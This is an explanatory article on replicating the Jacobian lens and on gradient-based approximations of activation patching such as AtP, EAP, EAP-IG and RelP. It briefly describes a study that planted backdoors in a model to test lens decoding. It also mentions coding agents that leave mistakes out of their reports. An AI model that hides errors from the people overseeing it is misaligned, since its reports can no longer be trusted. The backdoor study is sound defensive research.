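Anthropic's repository, *jacobian-lens*, includes the prompts for the paper's experiments and for its comparisons between lenses. One prompt is a face drawn in punctuation marks. At the "^" in the middle of the face, the lens outputs "nose" in the middle layers, although the word isn't in the prompt. Checking that a reimplementation gives the same result tests the whole program at once, including the tokenizer and the numbering of layers and positions.

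A reimplementation can easily read the wrong token position. For a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the repository's example reads the second-to-last token. The instructions for an upload called *jspace-lenses* use nearly the same prompt but read the last token, so the two output lists may differ even if both programs are correct.

A failed test prompt is harder to interpret than a failed exact check, because the model may be unable to answer the prompt. Nanda and his co-workers had to write new datasets for Qwen, and he recommends questions that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning. If a published lens exists for the same model, the replicator can run it on the same prompt. If the concept appears with the published lens but not with the new one, the error is probably in the new lens. If it appears with neither, the problem may be in the model,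 the prompt or the method.

### Lenses made for a different model or with different settings

Downloading a lens avoids having to fit one, but the file has to match the model. A program can't always detect a mismatch, because any matrices of the right size will load. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B both have 64 layers and a width of 5,120, so a lens for one loads into the other without an error. The same is usually true of a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

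*Silent Dissent* shows how much a mismatch of this kind can change a result. The researchers asked models two-step questions and had scripted peers insist on a wrong answer. They measured how often the lens placed the original intermediate concept among the top 100 tokens, minus the same rate for an unrelated concept. When Gemma gave in to its peers, this difference was 0.237 with the lens fitted on the instruction-tuned model and 0.105 with Neuronpedia's lens for the base model. Both values are clearly above zero, so the conclusion that the model still represents the concept holds with either lens, but the measured effect is less than half as large with the base model's lens.

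The two Gemma lenses may also differ in their fitting text and number of prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. But when the researchers refitted lenses for two other models, the results changed much less. The corresponding result for Llama went from 0.034 to 0.024, and the readings for Qwen3.5-4B on the development data changed by about 0.02 or less. Most of Gemma's difference of 0.13 therefore probably comes from using the base model's lens.

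Quantized weights, which store each number with fewer bits, raise a similar problem. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* is a lens for a model with about 950 billion parameters, fitted on the developer's official 4-bit version. At 16 bits per weight, the model would need about 1.9 terabytes of memory, more than the 1.1 terabytes on a machine with eight H200 processors. The 4-bit version needs about 0.53 terabytes, or 4.5 bits per weight including the scaling factors. The fit took 18.6 hours on two such machines, each processing half of the 250 prompts.

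The lenses from the two halves were very similar, with a median centered kernel alignment of 0.997 across layers (the maximum is 1). Both halves used the same 4-bit weights, so this similarity is little evidence of how quantization affects the lens. The upload includes no comparison with a lens from the full-precision model. Someone who studies the 4-bit model doesn't need one, since the lens describes exactly that model. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the 16-bit version could fit both kinds of lens on a smaller model and compare them.

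Lenses for the right model can still differ in their settings. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* covers eight models, and its uploader calls its settings faithful to the paper. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* also follows Anthropic's code, but the two releases differ in every setting listed below.

| Upload | Target layer | First positions skipped | Prompts | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
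| *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* | Second-last | 4 | 25 | The Pile |
| *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* | Last | 16 | 1,000 | FineWeb |

Skipping early positions matters because the first few often have unusually large activations. In the GPT-2 reimplementation, skipping 32 positions instead of none improved the average median rank of the model's predicted token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, although the logit lens still did better. The target layer is easy to check if the file includes its matrix, because that matrix is the identity.

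The number of prompts can also be a poor guide to how much computation went into a lens. A second upload named *jspace-lenses*, by a different person, has a lens for Qwen2.5-7B made from 1,000 prompts. It uses a randomized method with 32 projections, while the full method needs 3,584 backward passes per prompt. If the randomized method takes 32 passes per prompt, the 1,000 prompts took 32,000 passes, about as many as the full method needs for nine prompts.

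The eight-model upload also contains "R-lenses", which have the same format as its J-lenses but use deliberately altered gradients to give clearer readings in early layers. Because of these altered gradients, an R-lens should fail a finite-difference check even if its code is correct. Each file records the model, target layer, skipped positions and text, and these details are worth checking before looking for a bug.

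### Coding agents

Writing and debugging the code used to take much of a replicator's time. Nanda reports that a coding agent given the paper replicated the J-lens "pretty well". Someone who isn't a developer produced the GPT-2 reimplementation, with AI help on all the code. For *Silent Dissent*, the researchers used Claude Code to help write and run the experiments and discuss their design, and they checked every decision and result.

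Nanda recommends checking that the finished lens performs well and reading some individual test results, especially if the agent worked with little supervision. He found it harder to get an agent to implement the tests correctly than to get it to implement the lens. An average score can hide a mistake that is obvious in a few examples, such as a question the model can't answer or a list read at the wrong token. The agent may not mention the mistake in its report either, as in the acronym study that Bai and colleagues describe.

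Checks written by the same agent can catch some errors, but not a misread convention. If the agent interprets "layer 10" as the vector entering block 10, it will probably use that vector in the finite-difference test as well, and the test will pass. The checks therefore have to include a comparison with something the agent didn't write, such as Anthropic's code or a published lens whose settings are known.

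## Fitting the Jacobian lens on fewer prompts

Fitting a J-lens takes a lot of computing. The model's width fixes the number of backward passes per prompt, so most replicators save computing by using fewer prompts. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used 300, and Nanda used 25. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which compares how well models recognize danger, used 100 and describes this as Gurnee and colleagues' recommendation, although their default is 1,000. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used only 24 texts, all samples of step-by-step reasoning.

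### Why the noise falls as 1/√n

The fitted matrix is an average of n matrices, one for each prompt:

Ĵ = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

Consider a single entry of this matrix. Across all the texts that the researcher could have drawn, it has a mean μ, which the lens is supposed to estimate, and a standard deviation σ. If the researcher draws the prompts independently, the variances of the n values add up to nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

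variance of the average = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

The typical error is the square root of this, σ/√n. Every entry's error shrinks as 1/√n, so the error of the whole matrix does too. If a lens fitted on one prompt has relative error c (the size of the error divided by the size of the true average), a lens fitted on n prompts has relative error c/√n.

| Prompts | Compute, relative to 1,000 prompts | Noise, relative to 1,000 prompts |
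|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 |
| 25 | 2.5% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 15.8 |

Fitting the lens on 25 prompts instead of 1,000 therefore takes one-fortieth of the compute but makes the noise √40, or about 6.3, times as large. The added noise matters more if the 1,000-prompt lens is already noisy. If that lens has a relative error of 1%, the 25-prompt lens has an error of about 6%, which few readers would notice. If the error is 10% with 1,000 prompts, it rises to about 63% with 25.

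The n in the formula is the number of prompts, not token positions. Positions in the same text are usually related, so they add less information than the same number of positions from separate texts. If the Jacobians at any two positions in a prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the 112 positions left after skipping the first 16 of 128 carry as much information as about nine independent ones. Cutting the prompts to 64 tokens would leave 48 positions, which carry as much as about eight. Under this assumption, the cut would save about half the compute and barely increase the noise. However, it would also change what the lens measures, because the average would no longer include effects on tokens more than 64 positions later.

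The law describes the typical error, but an individual fit can have a much larger one. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobians of single prompts and positions are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. If an entry is usually around 1 and one prompt gives 50, that prompt adds about 2 to an average over 25 prompts but only 0.05 to an average over 1,000. Two 25-prompt lenses could differ mainly because one included such a prompt.

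Taking the median over prompts instead of the mean protects against this. But if the values are skewed, the median estimates a different quantity from the mean, and adding prompts won't make the two lenses converge. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 the choice made little difference, though the mean was slightly better at finding intermediate concepts when the target was the second-to-last layer.

### The sweep on Claude Sonnet 4.5

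To find out how much the noise matters in practice, Gurnee and colleagues fitted lenses for Sonnet 4.5 on between 1 and 1,000 prompts and gave each lens a reading test and a causal test. The reading test uses six kinds of task with a known intermediate concept, including two-step questions, arithmetic and misspelled words. A concept counts as found at k if it is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. The score is the area under the curve of concepts found against log k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first gets 1. In the causal test, they removed the activation's component along the concept's direction and measured how much the model's output changed.

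A J-lens fitted on as few as 10 prompts beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and adding more prompts improved it only modestly. Nanda reads the same results as showing that 10 prompts are "almost as good" as 1,000, and that a single prompt is "pretty respectable". A 10-prompt lens has ten times the noise of a 1,000-prompt lens, so the scores on this model can't depend strongly on the noise.

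The reading test is easy to pass, though, because a concept counts as found if it appears at any layer. Nanda points out that intermediate concepts are probably still present in late layers, where even the logit lens works fairly well. A noisy lens could miss "spider" in all the early layers, find it in a late one and score the same as a better lens. The sweep is therefore good evidence that 10 prompts are enough to find a concept somewhere in the network, but weaker evidence that they are enough to tell where it first appears.

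The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens also varies by task. With the full 1,000 prompts, it was modest for two-step questions and word associations and substantial for the other four tasks. When replicators use few prompts and test only two-step questions, as many do, a little noise could hide the difference between the lenses.

### Noise by layer in GPT-2 medium

The sweep measured how useful the lens was, not the error in the matrix itself. An engineer who fitted J-lenses on GPT-2 medium measured the matrix error directly by saving the running average at several points during the fit. The prompts were 128-token passages from Wikipedia. The error followed the 1/√n law but was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. The J-lens for layer 4 summarizes 20 later layers, whose response to the same change can vary greatly with the text.

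Because the error falls only with the square root of n, removing a fourfold difference takes 16 times as many prompts. Each prompt also takes longer for an early layer, because the backward pass has to go further. On an Nvidia L4 graphics processor, a backward pass for eight rows of the matrix took about 5 milliseconds plus 9 for every layer it crossed, or 185 milliseconds to reach layer 4 and 41 to reach layer 20. Reaching the same relative error at layer 4 as at layer 20 would therefore take about 16 × 185/41, or 72, times as much computing time. Someone who needs only the second half of the network can stop the backward pass at layer 12, which takes about half as long as going back to the start.

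The published timings are slightly inconsistent. At 22.4 seconds per prompt, fitting on 1,000 prompts would take 6.2 hours, but the stated total is about 6.7 hours. That total matches another figure, 40 minutes for 100 prompts, or 24 seconds per prompt. The difference is too small to affect the choice of n.

The engineer also measured the noise floor by fitting two lenses on separate sets of prompts. Subtracting one from the other cancels the true average and leaves only their errors:

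J_A − J_B = E_A − E_B

The two lenses' errors, E_A and E_B, are independent and equally likely to point in either direction, so their difference is typically as large as their sum. The average of the two lenses has an error of (E_A + E_B)/2, which is therefore typically half the size of the measured difference between them. For example, if two 25-prompt lenses differ by 40% of their size, the combined 50-prompt lens has a relative error of about 20%, and halving that to 10% would take 200 prompts.

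With 100 prompts, the error on GPT-2 medium was below this split-half difference, which the engineer took as support for saturation at that point. This criterion is lenient because the difference between two halves contains the noise of both and is about 1.4 times the error of either. A lens can meet it and still improve with more prompts. By the same 1/√n law, 400 prompts would have halved the remaining error.

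The change in the running average with each new prompt is a worse guide to the remaining error. The n-th prompt moves the average by about σ/n, while the remaining error is σ/√n. After 100 prompts, the error is about ten times as large as the latest change.

Some similarity scores also make two lenses look closer than they are. Centered kernel alignment, the score reported for the two halves of *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, compares only the pattern of similarities within each set of vectors. Rotating all the vectors of one lens together would leave the score unchanged, so a score near 1 can't be converted into a relative error.

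### Four prompts for a 397-billion-parameter model

Using fewer prompts is most attractive for large models. Nanda and his co-workers fitted a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on four prompts in about an hour, using eight H200 GPUs. The lens seemed to do reasonably well on their tests, but they write that they did not check it thoroughly.

At 15 minutes per prompt, 25 prompts would take just over six hours, and 1,000 would take more than ten days. But the hour may have included work other than fitting, since the Inkling model is more than twice as large and its fit took only about nine minutes per prompt on the same type of machine.

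This lens has 2.5 times the noise of Nanda's 25-prompt lens for the much smaller Qwen 3.6 27B, and nearly 16 times that of a 1,000-prompt one. The absolute size of that noise is unknown because there is no second lens to compare it with. Fitting one on a second set of four prompts would have taken another hour and given a split-half estimate. The fit shows that people outside the largest companies can make a lens for a model of this size, but it gives little evidence of how far to trust one made from four prompts. For models too large to run a backward pass on one machine, Nanda expects that getting the pass to work at all will be most of the difficulty, and that adding a few more prompts afterwards will be easy.

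### The error of any linear map

With unlimited prompts, the noise would vanish and the lens would contain the exact average Jacobian, but it would still replace many layers of nonlinear computation with a single matrix. Suppose the later layers computed x² from a number x with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The derivative, 2x, averages 2, and x² averages 1.25, so the line with that slope through the average point is 1.25 + 2(x − 1). At x = 2, the line gives 3.25, while the true value is 4. More samples would give more precise estimates of the slope and the average of x², but they would not remove the error of 0.75.

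In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyzed this error for the J-lens. They compared the average Jacobian with the least-squares map, the linear map that best predicts the final-layer vectors from the middle-layer one. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals that map's matrix, and only the curvature error remains. Otherwise, the difference between the two matrices adds a second error. On Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output. Early layers therefore have both more noise and more error that extra prompts can't remove.

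In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that transformer activations are known to be non-Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include a term for this in their formula, so the two groups mostly disagree about whether the J-lens is close to the least-squares map in practice.

The J-lens may not need to match the least-squares map. Nanda argues that a regression also picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept, including results the model computes only in later layers. If so, a J-lens that differs from the least-squares map could better show what the model has computed so far, and the difference would be part of the reason to use it.

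Ostrow and colleagues explain which directions remain after averaging. They show that a direction's strength in the lens is the product of three factors: how large its effect on the final layer is, how steady the effect is across later token positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. The number of prompts matters for the third factor. Suppose moving an activation in some direction has an equally strong but unrelated effect on each text. The true average effect is zero, but an average over n prompts retains 1/√n of the single-prompt strength, which is half with 4 prompts, a fifth with 25 and about 3% with 1,000. If the effects partly agree across texts, the shared part belongs to the true average, so adding prompts doesn't remove it.

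### Why interventions need a better lens

A small calculation can illustrate Nanda's expectation that lens errors matter more for interventions than for reading. Let v be the true J-lens vector for "spider", with a length of 1. The fitted vector is v + e, where e is a large error, half the length of v and at right angles to it.

Only the overlap between e and the activation affects the reading. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random vector of length 0.5 typically has an overlap of 0.5/√1,024, or about 0.016, with an activation of length 1. If the true score for "spider" is 0.2, an error of this size changes it by about 8%. The largest of 50,000 such errors, one for each token in the vocabulary, would be only about 0.07, so "spider" would probably remain near the top of the list.

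Now suppose that a researcher wants to remove the concept from an activation that contains 5 units of v and nothing along e. Projecting out the fitted vector subtracts

(5 / 1.25)(v + e) = 4v + 4e

where 1.25 is the squared length of v + e. One unit of "spider" is left, and the activation has gained 2 units in a direction that has nothing to do with spiders. Subtracting more, 5(v + e), would remove the concept completely but increase the unrelated part to 2.5 units. Nanda describes the same trade-off: a stronger intervention makes up for an incomplete removal, but it also adds more of the error. The later layers then process that error as if it were information.

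Real errors are probably worse than random ones, because they reflect the topics of the few fitting texts and so tend to lie in directions the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues' sweep on Sonnet 4.5 gives some reassurance, since 10 prompts were also enough to beat the other lenses in the causal test. But any change in the output counts in that test, whereas a swap has to produce one particular new answer, and the sweep did not include swaps.

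Lens noise also doesn't average out over many readings, because every reading uses the same matrix. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* counts words such as "false" and "wrong" among the lens's top ten tokens and averages over whole responses, many facts and 13 layers. If the 24-text lens ranks one of these words too high, it does so throughout. But the study uses the same lens for all its models, so this error should partly cancel when it compares them.

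### Changing the estimator

Besides reducing n, another way to save backward passes is to start each pass from a random mixture of all the output dimensions instead of a single dimension. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) uses this method. For a random vector c, a backward pass returns g = Jᵀc, and the outer products cgᵀ average to J over many draws. A few passes per prompt are enough for an unbiased estimate, but the random mixing adds error. With n prompts, k fresh Gaussian vectors per prompt and a model of width d, the added relative error is about √(d/(nk)), even if every prompt has the same Jacobian.

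If the program drew new vectors for every prompt, the added error for the randomized Qwen2.5-7B lens in *jspace-lenses* is √(3,584/32,000), or about 33%. The full method adds no such error. For the same number of backward passes, the full method on fewer prompts has a smaller expected squared error than independent Gaussian vectors on more prompts.

Yan and colleagues tried to improve the average by leaving out some pairs of positions. They measured each pair's energy, the squared size of the Jacobian from the earlier position to the later one. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total energy. Many of these linked a position to itself or a near neighbor, while others involved positions that influenced, or were influenced by, many others. They then fitted lenses for Qwen3-8B on the same 200 examples, keeping only the pairs with the highest energy. Their score counts the combinations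 of layer and position at which an intermediate concept is among the top ten tokens.

| Pairs kept | Two-step questions | Multilingual | Order of operations | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.58 | 40.07 | 12.82 | 18.71 |
| Top 50% | 15.58 | 38.53 | 12.56 | 18.60 |
| Top 20% | 16.35 | 48.40 | 17.36 | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 15.78 | 47.38 | 18.26 | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 13.26 | 31.56 | 11.82 | 16.45 |

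Keeping the top 20% raised the average score by 18%, but keeping only the top 1% made it lower than using everything. Scores on two-step questions did not improve at any setting. The score also rises when a lens shows the same concept in more places, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the lens finds concepts it previously missed. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished. They fitted every lens on 200 prompts, so the results don't show that filtering reduces the number of prompts needed.

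The filter may not save compute either. The usual backward pass returns only the summed effect on all target positions. The obvious way to separate the pairs is to run one pass for each target position, which takes up to 128 times as many passes for a 128-token prompt. Fitting on more prompts would often be a better use of that compute.

The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, avoids this problem because it sorts only the source positions, which the usual backward pass already keeps apart. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes it, the method groups the activations at each layer into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each cluster. It then combines the eight matrices:

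J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The method chooses the cluster weights so that the lens finds the intermediate concepts in a set of labelled questions. Weighting each cluster by its share of the positions would instead give the ordinary average. Clusters that give incoherent readings get a small or negative weight. The method also replaces the ordinary gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, a modified backward pass that keeps noise from building up in the normalizations and MLPs. The R-lenses in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* use the same kind of modification.

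*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* compared a J++-lens fitted on 64 prompts with a J-lens fitted on 300, both for Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers planted backdoors in the model, took the main directions in which its weights had changed, and checked how high each lens ranked a word that named the hidden behavior. The J++-lens ranked it higher than the J-lens in 11 of 12 settings and higher than the logit lens in all 12. The results were mixed when they decoded differences between activations instead of weights.

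So a lens can do better with about a fifth of the prompts, at least on this task. But the 12 settings are variants of five backdoors in one model, and the comparison doesn't show whether the clusters, the labelled questions or the modified gradients caused the improvement. The J++-lens also no longer estimates the average Jacobian, so if a 64-prompt J++-lens fails to reproduce a result from a 1,000-prompt J-lens, the smaller number of prompts is only one possible reason. If it does reproduce the result, the labelled questions may have helped, especially if they resemble the test questions.

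## Gradient estimates in place of activation patching

Activation patching takes one forward pass per activation, which is impractical in a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum et al., 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it has about 2.7 billion neuron activations, the individual numbers inside its MLPs. If each forward pass took a tenth of a second, patching them one at a time would take more than eight years.

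### One backward pass for all activations

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda presents it as a quick way to explore a model before using more rigorous methods.

Let a be an activation's value on the original prompt and a′ its value on another prompt. M is a score for the model's output, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a). A Taylor expansion writes this difference as a series:

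M(a′) − M(a) = (a′ − a)·∇M(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀH(a′ − a) + …

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, and H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

estimated effect = (a′ − a)·∇M(a)

One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every activation in the model, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of activations.

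Nanda calculated how much compute attribution patching saves for the 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Exact patching takes 120,000 forward passes, one for each head at each token. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda counts the backward pass as two forward passes, which makes the total four and the saving 30,000-fold. Counting it as one, because the method doesn't need gradients for the weights, raises the saving to 40,000-fold.

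The largest part of the error usually comes from the second term, which grows with the square of the change. Doubling a′ − a doubles the estimate but quadruples this part of the error. This fits Nanda's experience that the estimates are decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for whole residual-stream vectors. A model has far fewer residual-stream vectors than neurons, so exact patching of those vectors is often practical. Kramár and colleagues recommend gradients for neurons and heads but suggest exact patching for whole layers.

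### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two ways attribution patching can make an important component look unimportant.

One is saturated attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which it computes from a query vector at the current position and a key vector at the earlier one. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the head chooses between only two tokens, the weight on the first depends on the difference s between their scores:

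w = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose that s is 10 on the original prompt and −10 on the other. The weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005, so the head stops reading the first token and reads the second instead. But at s = 10 the curve is almost flat. Its slope is w(1 − w), or about 0.000045, and the gradient predicts a change of

0.000045 × (−20) ≈ −0.0009

The real change is about −1.0, roughly 1,100 times the gradient estimate. Gradients can also overestimate the change. If s starts at 0, where the slope is 0.25, and falls to −10, the predicted change is −2.5, but the weight falls only from 0.5 to almost 0.

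To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the layers that follow:

estimated effect = (w′ − w)·∂M/∂w

In the example, w′ − w is now exact. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes. In the paper's test on Pythia-12B, the fix removed most of the serious underestimates among attention components.

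The other failure occurs when effects nearly cancel. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, giving −0.9975, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

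The remedy, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it blocks the gradient through that layer's output, and it then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the model has 36 layers and the whole indirect effect goes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives 0.0025. GradDrop divides the sum by 35, one less than the number of layers:

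(1.00 + 34 × 0.0025) / 35 ≈ 0.031

This is much closer to the true 0.05. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons whose rankings improved greatly with GradDrop. For two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is consistent with indirect effects cancelling most of it. The third had no direct effect, so its underestimate must have had another cause, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled each other.

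AtP\* combines both fixes. It isn't always worth the extra backward passes, because cancellation depends on the prompt and matters less in an average over many prompts. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend using only the softmax fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### Estimates for connections

Circuit studies also need scores for the edges between components. Counting only attention heads and MLPs as components, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended attribution patching to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores an edge from component u to a later component v as

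(z′_u − z_u)·∇_v M

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the two prompts and ∇_v M is the gradient with respect to the input of v.

Syed and colleagues checked these scores against exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two sets of scores agreed only weakly (R² = 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that EAP doubles the apparent size of effects. However, the slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here that ratio is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02, so the two sets of scores had almost the same spread, and the weak correlation is enough to explain the slope.

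Some edges had inflated scores. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of one such edge from its original value to the patched one, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the original value predicted too large an effect.

Despite the weak correlation, EAP was good at recovering published circuits. It did better on two of three tasks than ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one after another using exact patching. One of the three tasks was indirect object identification (IOI), where a model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". EAP can recover circuits well despite the weak correlation because a circuit only has to include the right edges. Overestimating an important edge's effect lowers the correlation but leaves the edge in the circuit. The published circuits are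 also an imperfect standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, because the people who found them may have missed edges.

Hanna and colleagues tried to make the scores themselves more accurate. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

(z′_u − z_u)·(1/m) Σ ∇_v M(blend k), for k = 1 to m

The blends are evenly spaced along the straight line between the prompts' token embeddings, the vectors the model starts with. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. The real method changes the embeddings, but the effect of averaging is easiest to see when it is applied directly to s in the attention example. At s = 10, 6, 2, −2 and −6, the slopes are about 0.00005, 0.0025, 0.105, 0.105 and 0.0025. Their average is 0.043, which predicts a change of −0.86. With ten points, the prediction is −1.00.

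Averaging also lets researchers use KL divergence as the output score. This doesn't work with plain EAP, which takes the gradient on the unpatched run, where the divergence from the model's normal output is zero. Zero is the lowest value KL divergence can take, so every gradient there is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They judged each circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behavior remains when every edge outside the circuit carries values from the other prompt instead of the original. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, and circuits found with exact patching were sometimes more faithful than both. The components in EAP's circuits overlapped strongly with those found by exact patching even where EAP's circuits were less faithful, so Hanna and colleagues concluded that measuring overlap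 can't replace testing faithfulness.

### Relevance patching

Integrated gradients take several backward passes, while relevance patching (RelP) takes only one. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, the modified backward pass that the R-lenses also use. This pass treats parts of the computation as constants, including the attention weights, the division in the normalization and part of the activation function.

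The activation function GELU shows why this can help. It multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At x = −0.75 the function is near its lowest point, so its slope is only about 0.0008. If the other prompt moves x to 1, the output rises by 1.01, from −0.17 to 0.84, but the gradient predicts a rise of 1.75 × 0.0008, or about 0.001. RelP holds Φ(x) at its original value of 0.227 and predicts 1.75 × 0.227, or about 0.40. That is less than half the true change, but large enough for the component to stand out.

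Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, the largest being Qwen2-7B. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a Pearson correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, while RelP reached 0.956. RelP also did much better on residual-stream vectors, but its gains for attention outputs were smaller.

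A correlation of 0.006 could result from attribution patching badly misestimating one MLP rather than all of them. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP has a large effect that attribution patching estimates badly, and one such component can greatly reduce a Pearson correlation. If the same is true in GPT-2 Large, a rank correlation would have shown how well the method orders the other MLPs.

RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it misses any effect a component has by changing a later head's attention weights. In the saturation example, attribution patching would estimate 0.09% of the effect through the attention weight, while RelP would estimate none. This may partly explain the smaller gains for attention outputs.

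| Method | Passes per pair of prompts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Pearson correlation of 0.006 with exact patching (MLP outputs, GPT-2 Large) |
| AtP\* | Fewer than 4 forward, 1 backward plus 1 for each layer | Misses fewer important components than attribution patching (Pythia-12B) |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | R² of 0.27 with exact patching (small model, Python documentation) |
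| EAP-IG with m = 5 | 6 forward, 5 backward | Circuits at least as faithful as EAP's (six tasks, GPT-2 small) |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | Pearson correlation of 0.956 with exact patching (MLP outputs, GPT-2 Large) |

Only the figures for attribution patching and RelP come from the same experiment, so the table doesn't rank the five methods.

### Circuits in the MIB benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods on the same models and tasks. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 when the circuit produces the same difference in logits as the full model. The score below is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better. The table includes both Hanna and colleagues' original EAP-IG, which blends embeddings, and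 a slower version that blends activations inside the model.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Simple multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.56 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
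| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues consider EAP-IG with blended embeddings the best method overall, but its advantage over plain EAP is small. Across all 11 combinations of model and task, the average score (lower is better) is 0.07 for EAP-IG with blended embeddings, 0.08 for plain EAP and 0.09 for EAP-IG with blended activations. On the hard science questions, plain EAP did best of the three, with a fifth of the backward passes.

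The scores also depend little on small circuits, which are the ones researchers usually want. The area covers all circuit sizes from 0 to 100% of the edges, so circuits with up to 2% of the edges can add only about 0.02 if their faithfulness stays between 0 and 1. A difference of 0.01 between two methods could come from large circuits that researchers would not try to interpret.

The poor results for exact patching are surprising, because the gradient methods are supposed to approximate it. Exact patching was the best method for IOI in GPT-2 small but far behind the others in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and tested how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the rest. Exact patching scored 0.28 and EAP scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

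They suggest two reasons for the score of 0.28. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Sampling noise alone should push a score towards 0.5, not well below it, so the small number of examples probably doesn't fully explain the result. Exact edge patching took too long to run on the larger models, so the benchmark can't show whether the gradient methods agree with it there.

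### Exact patching depends on its own settings

Exact patching measures the effect of one particular replacement, but researchers still have to choose the replacement and the score. Besides the GPT-2 XL tests described earlier, Zhang and Nanda looked for 13 attention heads that earlier researchers had placed in the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

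When the score was the change in the probability of the right answer, each kind of corruption revealed six of the 13 heads, but the two sets shared at most four. With noise, one head that earlier work had found to help with the task appeared to harm it. When the score was the difference in logits, both kinds of corruption revealed only one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. A researcher who used only one of these settings would have missed important parts of the circuit, even with exact measurements.

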